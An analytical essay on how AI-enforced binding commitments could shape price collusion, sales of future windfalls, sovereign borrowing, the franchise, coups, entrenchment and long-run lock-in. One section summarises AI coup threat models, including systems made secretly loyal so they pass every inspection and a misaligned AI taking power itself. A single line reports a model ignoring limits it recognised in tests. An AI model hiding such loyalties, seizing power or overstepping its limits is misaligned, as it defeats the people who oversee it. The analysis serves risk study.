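- If B charges the low price, A's program matches it and both earn 1 on the first day. On the second day B earns 1 again if A's program is still there, and at most 3 if it isn't. B's average total is at most 2 + 2*m*.
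- If B charges the high price, it earns 2 on the first day and 2 again if A's program is still there. Its average total is at least 4 − 2*m*.

B therefore prefers the high price if *m* is below one half. A can foresee this, so even if both firms now charge the low price, A gains by installing the matching program and waiting for B to read it. Salcedo concludes that, under certain conditions, pricing programs inevitably lead to collusion. B must be able to see A's program, and A must be unlikely to replace it before B responds. Better verification and firmer commitments would make both conditions easier to meet.

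The economists MacKay and Brown showed that prices can rise even if only one firm has a fast pricing program. Suppose two shops have no costs and share eight customers. At equal prices each serves four, and a shop loses one customer to the other for every dollar it charges above the other's price. If they choose prices at the same time, both charge 4 dollars and earn 16. Now one shop installs a program that always sets the most profitable price in response to the other's. The slower shop knows that the program will follow any price cut, so cutting its price wins fewer customers than before. It raises its price to 6 dollars and earns 18. The shop with the program then charges 5 dollars and earns 25. The eight customers pay 43 dollars in total instead of 32.

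Neither shop has made an agreement or punished the other. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that such cases are not collusion, because collusion requires each firm to give up profit now in return for more later. The faster shop doesn't give up any current profit, since it always sets the price that is most profitable at that moment.

Competition law is poorly prepared for either case. Harrington, in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, explains that judges look for a "meeting of minds", which programs that set prices by themselves don't have. In his view, firms collude when they use strategies that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Courts have not tried to identify those strategies directly, because the strategies are hidden in managers' heads. With a pricing program, the strategy is written in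 code. If rivals can read the code, an investigator with a warrant could read it too, so open commitments might make cartels easier to prove. That advantage would disappear if firms used zero-knowledge proofs to convince each other, without showing their programs to anyone, that the programs would match price cuts.

### What pricing software does now

Automated pricing is common, but much of the research on it concerns programs that learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. They also review evidence that programs may already have learned to collude in some industries. Using such a program does not bind its owner, who can switch it off at any time.

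Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that pricing software is trained on past sales and keeps adjusting to new data, and that its developers disclose little about how it works. A competitor may be able to guess how the program behaves from its prices, but would learn much less than by reading the program itself, as firms do in Salcedo's model.

In theory, a shared adviser can raise prices through the information it gives firms, without learning or commitment. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, modelled an algorithm that knows more about demand or costs than the competing firms it advises. In the case of demand, firms are most tempted to undercut each other when they know that demand is exceptionally high. The algorithm therefore serves them best by reporting demand exactly up to a certain level and, above that,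 revealing only that it is high. Prices then become rigid and sometimes exceed even what a monopolist would charge.

In the closest experiment with recent AI agents, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Salcedo's pricing game. The agents settled on tit-for-tat programs, which would keep prices high if two sellers used them. But the agents weren't selling anything, and their cooperation seems to have come more from learning than from commitment. None of this shows AI sellers binding themselves to a high price that rivals have verified, so Salcedo's mechanism is more a warning about what better commitment devices could do than a description of present markets.

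### Selling a windfall before it arrives

People can also bind themselves to terms that they or their children will regret. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States claims some stars and gives every citizen an equal, tradable share in them, called a star credit. If star credits came to make up most of the country's wealth, a person who had sold theirs in advance would have given up almost everything.

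Common-law courts would probably not enforce such a sale. Until the government confirms that it will issue star credits, the seller has only a hope of receiving one, not a right they could transfer. Even when future income is certain, the law restricts people's freedom to sign it away, to protect them from bad bargains. The essay concludes that such deals would have to rely on private enforcement, and argues that private arbitrators probably could not enforce them without the coercive power of courts.

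An AI system might be able to make such a sale binding. The seller could give it control of the account that will receive the star credit, with instructions to pass the credit to the buyer at once. As with the drone treaty, this would work only if the system controlled all the relevant means. Otherwise, the seller could open a second account and ask the government to pay into it. The buyer would therefore also want control over the seller's official identity, or at least a large deposit. A government could prevent this arrangement by paying only into accounts that it knows the citizen controls.

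Courts can also release people from contracts on grounds such as duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, though poor judgement alone isn't enough. If an AI system had already transferred the star credit, the court would have to make the buyer return it. It could compel a local bank to do so, but perhaps not an anonymous buyer abroad. AI enforcement would therefore weaken this protection most for people who had dealt with buyers the court couldn't compel.

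Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows how quickly an equal distribution can become unequal. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. According to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with enormous wealth. Another cause was the government's decision in 1995 to pledge stakes in some of the largest companies to well-connected banks as security for loans it never repaid.

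The Russians who sold made ordinary sales, and ordinary property rights were enough to make the results last. They could sell only what they had already received. Enforceable contracts over future income would let people sell even earlier, when they knew still less about the value of what they were giving up. That value is hard to guess. When someone first seriously proposed auctioning the right to use radio frequencies, people treated the idea as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than 600 million dollars and later ones raised tens of billions.

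Selling a claim for a low price can be reasonable. Suppose a household sells its claim for 20 and the claim later turns out to be worth 10,000. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, the claim was worth 10 on average and the household got a good price. If the chance was one in ten, the claim was worth 1,000 on average and the household sold it for far too little. A court that saw only the outcome couldn't tell which case it was dealing with. The household might also have needed the 20 for food, and a ban on selling would then have hurt it.

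A family that sells too cheaply today can usually recover some of the loss by working. According to the essay, this may stop being possible if human labour loses much of its value, making the loss from a bad early sale practically permanent. The family would depend on whatever it had kept, while the buyer could reinvest the gains.

A government could still tax the buyers and share out the proceeds without asking a court to cancel any contracts, so AI enforcement between private parties would not directly weaken that remedy. But the government would have to be able and willing to collect the tax from people who now hold most of the country's wealth.

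## How binding commitments could entrench political power

A government with enough power to tax away a speculator's fortune can also use that power to take an ordinary family's savings. People who lend to a ruler or fight for one want assurance that he will keep his word, but he can't easily give it if he controls the courts and the army. Rulers have mostly dealt with this by letting other people become strong enough to resist or remove them. If an AI system could by itself make a ruler's promises binding, he might gain people's trust without sharing power.

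### England after 1688

English kings of the early seventeenth century were bad debtors. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a one-year loan of nearly 100,000 pounds that James I raised in London in 1617 at 10 percent interest. When it came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for the next several years and didn't get their principal back until 1628. Few people lent to the Crown willingly, so it raised most of its loans under threat.

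After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed James II, Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694, the new Bank of England handled the government's loans. If the Crown had stopped paying interest on its old debts to the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop making payments, so the Crown could hardly default and keep borrowing.

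| Year | Government spending (million pounds) | Government debt (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 |

North and Weingast compiled these figures from several sources and offer them only as a guide to the trend. Prices rose by about 23 percent between 1688 and 1697, so inflation explains little of the increase in debt. They also report that the interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent on the first loans in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the 1730s. They conclude that lenders had come to trust the government's promises.

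Later research casts doubt on how quickly that happened. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. *Financial Developments in London* (Sussman) adds that modest improvements in the city's finance during the seventeenth century had already helped lower the cost of capital.

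The growth in debt is stronger evidence of trust, but it doesn't prove that trust had grown as much as the debt had. Parliament had also raised taxes, and lenders will lend more to a government with more revenue even if they trust it no more. The case suggests that the new constraints helped the state to borrow over several decades, while lenders watched how it behaved in one war after another. If lenders could verify a commitment in advance, they might believe it sooner, which would appeal to a government that wanted to borrow quickly.

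The settlement held because each side had reasons to keep it. The king got enough money to fight France, and he knew that his opponents had dethroned Charles I and James II. North and Weingast argue that Parliament didn't start plundering people itself because it needed the Crown to propose any spending and faced courts it did not control. The merchants who backed Parliament's leading party also wanted limited government. However, the king had made his credible promise to people with property, whom Parliament represented. The great majority of the population had no vote, and the wealthy had made no such promise to the poor.

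### Why an autocrat needs a court that can remove him

Even a ruler who answers to no parliament needs his supporters to trust his promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) considers the people who fight to bring a leader to power and expect a reward afterwards. Once his rivals are dead, the leader can save money by not rewarding these supporters. They can foresee this, so they won't fight for him unless something will force him to pay.

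In Myerson's example, the ruler of an island collects 90 a year, and a challenger attacks every five years on average. Each side has 30 captains, so the ruler has an even chance of winning. Fighting a battle costs a captain 5, and pay of 2.5 a year is just enough to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler pays his captains 75 a year and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat and his preference for earlier income, his position is worth 100 to him in total.

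If he stops paying and all his captains refuse to fight in the next battle, he still keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. That is much more than 100, so the threat of desertion doesn't deter him, and nobody joins him in the first place. But if the captains can depose him as soon as he cheats, cheating is worth nothing and he pays. On the eve of his first battle, a leader has prospects worth 50 if his followers can remove him, and none if they can't, because he has no army.

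Myerson calls the body that can remove the ruler a court, in the sense of a prince's court. There, the captains can see how the ruler treats each of them, and even an empty chair is a warning to the others that something is wrong. In this example, an absolute ruler who deals with each captain separately could keep a credible force only against rivals with about 12 captains or fewer. Myerson traces the idea to Xenophon's account of Cyrus the Great, who built an empire on his reputation for rewarding his captains after victory.

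An AI system might replace the court as the enforcer of the ruler's promises. Suppose it controls the treasury and pays each captain 2.5 a year for as long as the ruler stays in power and the captain fights. The ruler can no longer cheat, so the captains will follow him even if they can't depose him. He still keeps 15 a year, and he avoids one risk of having a court. Myerson notes that captains who can enforce their promised pay might demand more. If all 30 insisted on sharing everything, each would get 3 and the ruler nothing.

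In Myerson's model, the captains use their power only when the ruler breaks his promises to them. Real courtiers also turn on rulers who lose wars or start killing their own ministers, and the wider population sometimes benefits when they do. A ruler who replaced the court with a payment system would remove that check. The loss would be limited, though, because a court protects the ruler's supporters and may well help him rob everyone else.

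The captains would also have to ask who controls the AI. The ruler's promise is no better than before if he can reprogram it, and the captains have a court again if they can reprogram it together. He becomes both trustworthy and hard to remove only if neither side can change the system, and nobody can yet verify that for a complex AI. Each captain could also use the technology against the ruler, by installing a program that withdraws his own troops as soon as the ruler cheats any other captain. This would make the court's threat faster and more certain.

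Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces the leader's control over power and resources. On that view, a council with no real power would not reassure anybody. An AI guarantee would be an exception, since it could hold the ruler to his promises to supporters without strengthening a possible successor.

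### The vote as a promise to share

Rulers have also had to make promises to people outside the elite. Britain extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich elite feared a revolution and could not credibly promise to share its wealth in any other way, so it gave votes to people who were likely to tax it.

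In a simplified version of their model, the players are patient, so what happens in any single period hardly matters to them. A revolution would give the poor the equivalent of 5 per period, after subtracting the wealth that the fighting destroys, and would leave the elite with nothing. The elite can transfer at most 8 per period to the poor, because higher taxes would drive people into work that the state can't tax. The poor are organised enough to revolt in only one period out of four.

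The elite has a reason to pay the poor only when a revolt threatens, which happens in one period out of four. Its promise to share is therefore worth an average of 8 × 1/4 = 2 per period to the poor, less than the 5 they would get from a revolution. If the elite gives the poor the vote, the poor become the majority and can tax the rich 8 every period. The poor prefer this to a revolution, and the elite prefers it to losing everything.

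Frequent threats of revolt can make democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt in more than five periods out of eight, the elite would have to pay them so often that its promise to pay would be worth more than 5, and the elite could keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while its oligarchy stayed in control. In Britain and France, where socialist parties were weaker, the elites extended the vote.

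Now suppose the elite can bind itself to pay slightly more than 5 in every period, whether or not a revolt threatens. An AI system that controlled the tax accounts might make the payments automatically. The poor would no longer gain by revolting, and the elite would keep power and save nearly 3 per period compared with democracy. This is an untested inference from the model. It implies that some people got the vote because their rulers had no better way to make a credible promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize awarded partly for this work, uses the same kind of commitment problem to explain why bad institutions persist, but in this case solving the problem could preserve the rule of a few.

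The elite could already use its reputation to make its promises credible, but reputation is weaker than a binding payment. Acemoglu and Robinson show that if the poor remember broken promises and punish them later, the elite can avoid extending the vote in more cases, but not when threats of revolution are rare enough. With the binding payment, the elite could avoid extending the vote even then.

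The simple version also makes the timing look more certain than it is. In 2018, Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to the article's main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on it. Even in the example, if the poor were patient and expected to get the vote at the next threat of revolt, they might accept one more payment now, which would tempt the elite to delay. The elite couldn't delay every time, though, because its promise would then be worth only 2 again.

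### Would a guaranteed income have replaced the vote?

The inference depends on the threat of revolution having been the main reason for reform. There is good evidence that this threat mattered in Britain. Riots spread through the countryside in 1830, and when the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced his reform the next year, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park.

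Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations, and a guaranteed payment would have worked differently under each of them.

- Members of the elite may have come to believe that more people deserved the vote. Money would then have been a poor substitute, because the reformers wanted to give people a say. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably mattered more when women gained the vote.
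- Factions within the elite may have recruited new voters to help defeat each other. A party that needs votes gains little from a machine that keeps the poor content without voting.
- The middle class may have pushed for reform to gain power for itself. A payment large enough to satisfy the poor might not have satisfied manufacturers who wanted to change the laws on trade.

In 2004, the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered another explanation, that much of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would force politicians to win votes with public services, such as clean water, instead of favours to a few. A binding commitment to pay the poor would not remove politicians' incentive to offer those favours.

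Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the motives proposed by the three rival explanations all probably contributed, but argue that the threat of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to poorer people. If they are right, binding payments might have delayed reform there by decades. If the other motives were strong, reform might have come anyway, perhaps more slowly. The possibility of delay is more worrying for present autocracies, whose rulers do not intend to hold free elections and mainly fear revolt.

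The bargain also depends on the vote lasting, and in the model the elite can never take it back. But in France, a new republic introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and fell to a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen but argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have votes and parties. The people who gain the vote might therefore want a binding commitment too, to protect it.

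### Machines that replace the supporters

A ruler with automated forces would need to reward fewer supporters and would have less reason to fear a revolt. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

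Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, as *AI-enabled coups* points out. This gives many people a chance to refuse orders. Suppose a general needs 20 officers for a coup, and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the plot has only about a 12 percent chance of staying secret. Twenty copies of the same AI model would probably all make the same decision, so a general who could make one copy obey could expect the others to obey too.

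*AI-enabled coups* describes three dangers. First, an institution's leader could make its AI workforce loyal to him personally. A president, for example, might openly require military robots to obey him even when his orders are illegal. Second, someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to a company's chief executive, so that they pass every inspection but serve him once a coup begins. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan an attack that nobody else could anticipate.

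In Myerson's example, machines that fight without pay would free the ruler from having to promise 75 of his 90 to captains. In the franchise example, they would make a revolution less likely to succeed. If the value of a revolution to the poor fell from 5 to 1, the elite's unreliable promise, worth 2, would be enough to prevent it. The elite could then stay in power without extending the vote or binding itself to make payments. It might offer a generous guaranteed income while people can still revolt, and nothing once they can't. People who expect this have reason to insist early on a commitment that the future army can't undo.

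The risk of losing control of the AI limits how far a plotter can dispense with people. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone staging such a coup has to trust the AI with the power to carry it out, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. This should deter careful plotters, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway, and everyone else would suffer for the mistake.

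*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping data centres and key parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would mainly address exclusive access to advanced AI. They would do less against a head of state who orders loyal systems through the normal chain of command.

### Forces that obey a constitution

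The same ability to fix a machine's loyalties could be used to prevent coups. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes military and police AI systems built to obey a constitution and stop anyone from violating it. Such systems would refuse a president's order to close parliament, for example. They would also watch for attempts to build forces not loyal to the constitution, and would consult a separate AI, trained to interpret the document, whenever its meaning was disputed.

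An AI army committed to obeying the constitution would work best where the law is clear, but in many coups both sides claim the law supports them. In June 2009, the Honduran army seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The Supreme Court had ordered his arrest after he pressed ahead with a poll on rewriting the constitution, and his opponents said he wanted to abolish its ban on re-election. But the constitution also forbade sending a Honduran citizen into exile, and the United Nations General Assembly condemned the removal as a coup. An AI army would have had to decide which orders were lawful, so whoever had trained it to interpret the constitution might effectively have chosen the president.

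The system could also fail by ignoring limits that it recognises, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in tests. In an army, even rare lapses could allow a coup.

If machine enforcement of a constitution did work, it would stop unlawful changes that people later came to value. English law in 1688 gave nobody the authority to depose James II, so an army perfectly loyal to the existing constitution would have defended him. North and Weingast argue that removing two kings helped make later kings keep their promises. A revolution against the British elite in 1831 would also have been illegal, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the possibility of one helped produce democracy. A constitution enforced by machines therefore needs a lawful way to remove the government, because the unlawful ways may no longer exist.

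### Laws that bind later majorities

Legislators can try to entrench a policy without AI. Suppose a party with 51 of 100 seats passes a law and adds that repeal requires 67 votes. At the next election, its opponents win 60 seats and still can't repeal it. Some constitutions go further and make certain provisions unamendable. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, the federal system or the protection of human dignity. In 1933, the German parliament had voted, by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, to let Hitler's government make laws by itself.

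Under the traditional view in Britain and the United States, an ordinary legislature may not bind its successors, because today's majority has no better right to govern than tomorrow's. *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that neither the American constitution nor good policy justifies a general ban on entrenched statutes, and that legislatures already constrain their successors in many other ways. A government that borrows heavily, for example, leaves the next one with less to spend. Entrenchment can also be useful, since a firm will invest more readily in a power station if the next parliament can't change the rules, just as lenders were readier to trust a king who couldn't rewrite a loan alone.

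But a government that inherits a debt can still choose whether to pay it by raising taxes or cutting spending, as its voters prefer, while one that inherits an unrepealable law has no choice about keeping it. In 2003, the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed a compromise that would let a legislature entrench a law only by the same large majority that it requires for repeal. In the example, the first party would have needed 67 votes to impose its 67-vote rule. The compromise would stop narrow majorities from entrenching their policies, but a party that won a single landslide could still entrench its own.

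Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs widened the dispute in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015). They argued that a party can get much the same result without restricting repeal, by changing who votes, how districts are drawn or how strong each side's supporting organisations are. A popular benefit can also be hard to abolish, since the people who receive it will vote against anyone who tries. Levinson and Sachs doubt that lawyers can justify condemning formal entrenchment while accepting other methods that work as well or better.

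Formal entrenchment is often weaker because officials can get around it. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons for most early elections. In October 2019, after the government had failed to get that majority, Parliament passed a short Act by simple majority to hold the election anyway. An AI system could block such workarounds by enforcing the formal rule as written. If the system that ran elections or paid out public money accepted only a two-thirds vote, an Act passed by simple majority would have no practical effect. A few lines in a statute could then bind later majorities more firmly than a redrawn electoral map, which would reverse Levinson and Sachs's comparison.

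### Protecting rights without protecting incumbents

Defenders of entrenchment usually want to protect rights. A majority that can abolish elections or jail its critics can stop later majorities from forming, so making the rights to vote and to criticize the government hard to repeal keeps more decisions open than it closes. But people in power can describe almost any privilege as a right. Until 1808, the United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and prohibited amendments to that clause. Slave traders saw this as protecting their property, and the enslaved people had no part in the agreement.

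A useful test of a rule is whether it makes the people who wrote it easier or harder to replace. A ban on imprisoning opposition candidates makes whoever is in office easier to replace. A rule that the ruling party appoints the election commission makes that party harder to replace, even if the statute describes it as a guarantee of stable elections. Unlike a party that has just won, people who agree on a rule before they know who will hold power have a reason to protect the losers and keep officeholders replaceable.

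Hungary shows how a governing party can use a reasonable safeguard to entrench its own rules. In 2010, the party Fidesz won about 53 percent of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament. It used that majority to adopt a new constitution in 2011 and to place many subjects, including the electoral system, under laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. Requiring broad agreement on election rules is reasonable in itself, but Fidesz had written these rules alone, and a later government with an ordinary majority couldn't change them. The requirement that McGinnis and Rappaport propose would not have prevented this, because Fidesz had the two-thirds majority. Requiring support from more than one party, or approval by two parliaments with an election in between, might have prevented it.

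A protection against incumbents can also fail because it is too easy to escape. The Honduran constitution banned presidential re-election and prohibited amending the ban. The Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. An AI system that ran the ballot and couldn't accept a sitting president as a candidate would have stopped him. But it would also have kept the ban in place even if nearly all Hondurans had wanted to lift it.

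By this standard, the elite's guaranteed payment of 5 is a right that entrenches incumbents. The poor could enforce it even against the elite, and it might make them much better off. But they could not raise the payment to 8, or change anything else the elite decided, because they would have accepted an income instead of the power to remove the elite.

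## When a commitment can no longer be undone

Some researchers think that AI systems could go on enforcing a rule such as Honduras's ban on presidential re-election for millions of years.

### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another would be groups of settlers leaving for distant stars in different directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again.

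They measure the uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who can't predict things like the weather or the genes of people not yet born. Suppose this observer gives each of ten constitutions an equal chance of governing the world in a thousand years. If a treaty raises one constitution's chance to 95 percent, the treaty has locked it in. A ruler's belief that his dynasty will last forever doesn't lock it in, because lock-in depends on the observer's estimate.

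The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that definition because it requires them to decide who is able to change what. For example, an AI built to dislike a certain change might be physically able to make it and still never do so. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it treats a society that rashly locked in its first guess the same as one that thought for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind.

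In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the cases that concern him most, the people in power could change things and never will. Defining it as a persistent state doesn't work well either, since a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts. He thinks the 2023 definition is the best available, but notes that it has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

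### Who could still change it

Suppose North and South cap their drones at 1,000 each, and fifty years later many people want a different cap. The original cap could stay in place for any of three reasons.

- Nobody can change it. The two states built an enforcer strong enough to resist them both, and it takes no new instructions. Only this commitment is irrevocable.
- Those who could change it will not. Both governments could end the treaty tomorrow, but their leaders owe their positions to it.
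- One party can veto the change. North wants a cap of 1,500, the treaty requires both signatures, and South refuses.

North may be able to pay South not to veto a higher cap. If the higher cap is worth 30 to North and costs South 10, a payment of 20 leaves both better off. Citizens can persuade or replace unwilling leaders, as long as they still have the power to do so. If nobody can change the cap, neither a payment nor an election will help.

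AI could make people's unwillingness to undo a commitment last as long as an inability to undo it. MacAskill points out that a future dictator might design most of the population, since most new minds would probably be artificial. Such a regime wouldn't need to watch its citizens if it knew that they would never want to rebel. The citizens would in a sense be free to change the arrangement, but they almost certainly wouldn't.

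### Why parties might rule out changes they all want

Two parties can benefit from forbidding a later change that both would welcome when the time comes. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) illustrate this with a school test in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they won't study.

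Pay contracts have the same problem. Suppose a manager will earn 64 if a project succeeds and 16 if it fails, and hard work raises the chance of success from one quarter to three quarters. The manager dislikes risk, so he values pay at its square root, and working hard subtracts 2 from that value. If he works hard, his expected value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 − 2 = 5. If he slacks, it is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, so the contract offers just enough to make hard work worthwhile.

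Once the manager has done the work, but before anyone knows the result, the owner expects to pay him 52 on average. The manager values this uncertain pay the same as a guaranteed 49, so both would gain by fixing his pay at 50. But if he expects that offer, he has no reason to work, because he will get 50 whether or not he does.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, showed that an owner who can make such offers can't be certain of getting high effort. In equilibrium, the manager randomises, and the chance that he slacked is what keeps the contract in force. Under the original terms, a manager who slacked costs only 28 on average. An owner who can't tell who worked, and who offers everyone a fixed 49, saves 3 on each manager who worked and loses 21 on each who slacked. The offer loses money if more than one in eight slacked. (It matters who makes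 the offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that two other economists found that the original contract can survive if the employee proposes the new terms.)

In the 1988 working paper that preceded their article, Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that this may help explain why a manager's pay often doesn't depend on the firm's performance after he retires, even where that performance would show how well he did his job.

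Deterrence weakens for the same reason. *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of the market. The contract promises severance pay so high that the firm would keep all its workers, and keep its output high, even if a rival arrived. Suppose that after a rival arrives, keeping a worker loses the firm 3 and dismissing one costs it 5. The firm keeps the worker, and the rival can't make a profit.

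But suppose the job is worth only 1 more to the worker than the next best one. Once the rival has entered, the firm can offer the worker 2 to leave, and each gains 1. The firm then cuts its output, which leaves room for the rival. A rival that foresees this will enter, so the contract doesn't deter it. Dewatripont found that private information can restore the deterrent. For example, workers who can't tell how much the firm is losing might refuse to settle for less. In *Commitment without reputation*, Gerratana and Kockesen (2015) later worked out which contracts with third parties survive renegotiation in a broader class of games with private information.

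States can be tempted in the same way to waive a treaty's penalties. If North exceeds the cap and the penalty is a trade embargo that leaves each state 10 worse off, both would rather drop the embargo once the drones exist. North can predict this, so the threat does little to deter it.

Dewatripont and Maskin consider a clause that makes the parties pay a large sum to an outsider if they ever renegotiate. The parties could bribe the outsider to waive the payment, so the clause works only if the outsider is incorruptible. An enforcing AI might take that role, since it has no use for a bribe unless its makers gave it a use for one. Parties can also commit themselves by being unable to act. A bank that has already lent all its money can't rescue a failing business, so weak businesses are less likely to start projects in the hope of a rescue.

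Ignorance can also help a commitment last. Dewatripont and Maskin show that parties sometimes do better by choosing not to monitor each other, because new information gives them new reasons to renegotiate. Two states that verify everything about each other's forces may therefore have a more credible treaty but also be more tempted to rewrite it.

However, this case against renegotiation assumes that the original contract is complete, apart from what the parties can't observe, so they could have written any useful revision into it at the start. Real agreements leave gaps. After the invention of the drone that splits into ten, for instance, both states might want to change the cap for reasons unrelated to forgiving a breach. An irrevocable treaty would prevent this harmless change as well as forgiveness. An enforcer that allowed only the harmless change would have to tell the two apart, and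 a state that had cheated would claim that circumstances had changed.

Freedom to renegotiate also doesn't help outsiders who want a change that the signatories refuse. Suppose North and South divide a river between them and leave no water for East, a country downstream. They can revise the treaty whenever they like, but they have no reason to. People born later in North and South may be in much the same position as East if the treaty was written to suit their grandparents. Renegotiation sometimes helps outsiders by accident, as it helps the rival in Dewatripont's example.

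### How AI could make a constitution permanent

Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill illustrates the argument with a country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants to fix its constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, and gives the AGI command of loyal automated forces. It also stores copies of the AGI in many places and regularly reloads the original to check the versions that have been learning since.

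For a commitment to become irreversible, its terms must first survive unchanged. Written constitutions last, but they answer few new questions, and nobody can ask the people who wrote them what they meant. An AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with a new institution's founders and later apply what it learned. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Computers can also correct copying errors. If each of three copies has a one in a million chance of getting a particular bit wrong, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. This requires the errors to be independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake can destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid, and there is little reason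 to disagree. But exact copying also preserves any mistakes the founders made.

The AGI must also aim at what the founders wanted, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough. The AGI wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people. It could also be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban faster but less reliable systems. Small differences between its aims and the founders' might not matter either, since an AI that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge odd cases as long as it stops the clear ones.

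Only an institution that is already dominant can make these savings, because developers who are still racing each other don't have time for slow checks. Failure at this step could also produce a lock-in, though not one that any founder had chosen. Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned systems could end up in control if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment.

Even an aligned AGI might change as it learned about the world, as people do. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several ways to prevent such drift:

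- For an important decision, the institution starts up the original AGI, which has had no chance to drift.
- It briefs several copies in different ways and has them discuss the answer.
- Copies that have learned little supervise copies that have learned a lot, and stop anything catastrophic.
- If some argument makes the copies disagree, the institution keeps its systems away from that argument and picks a safe but inferior option.

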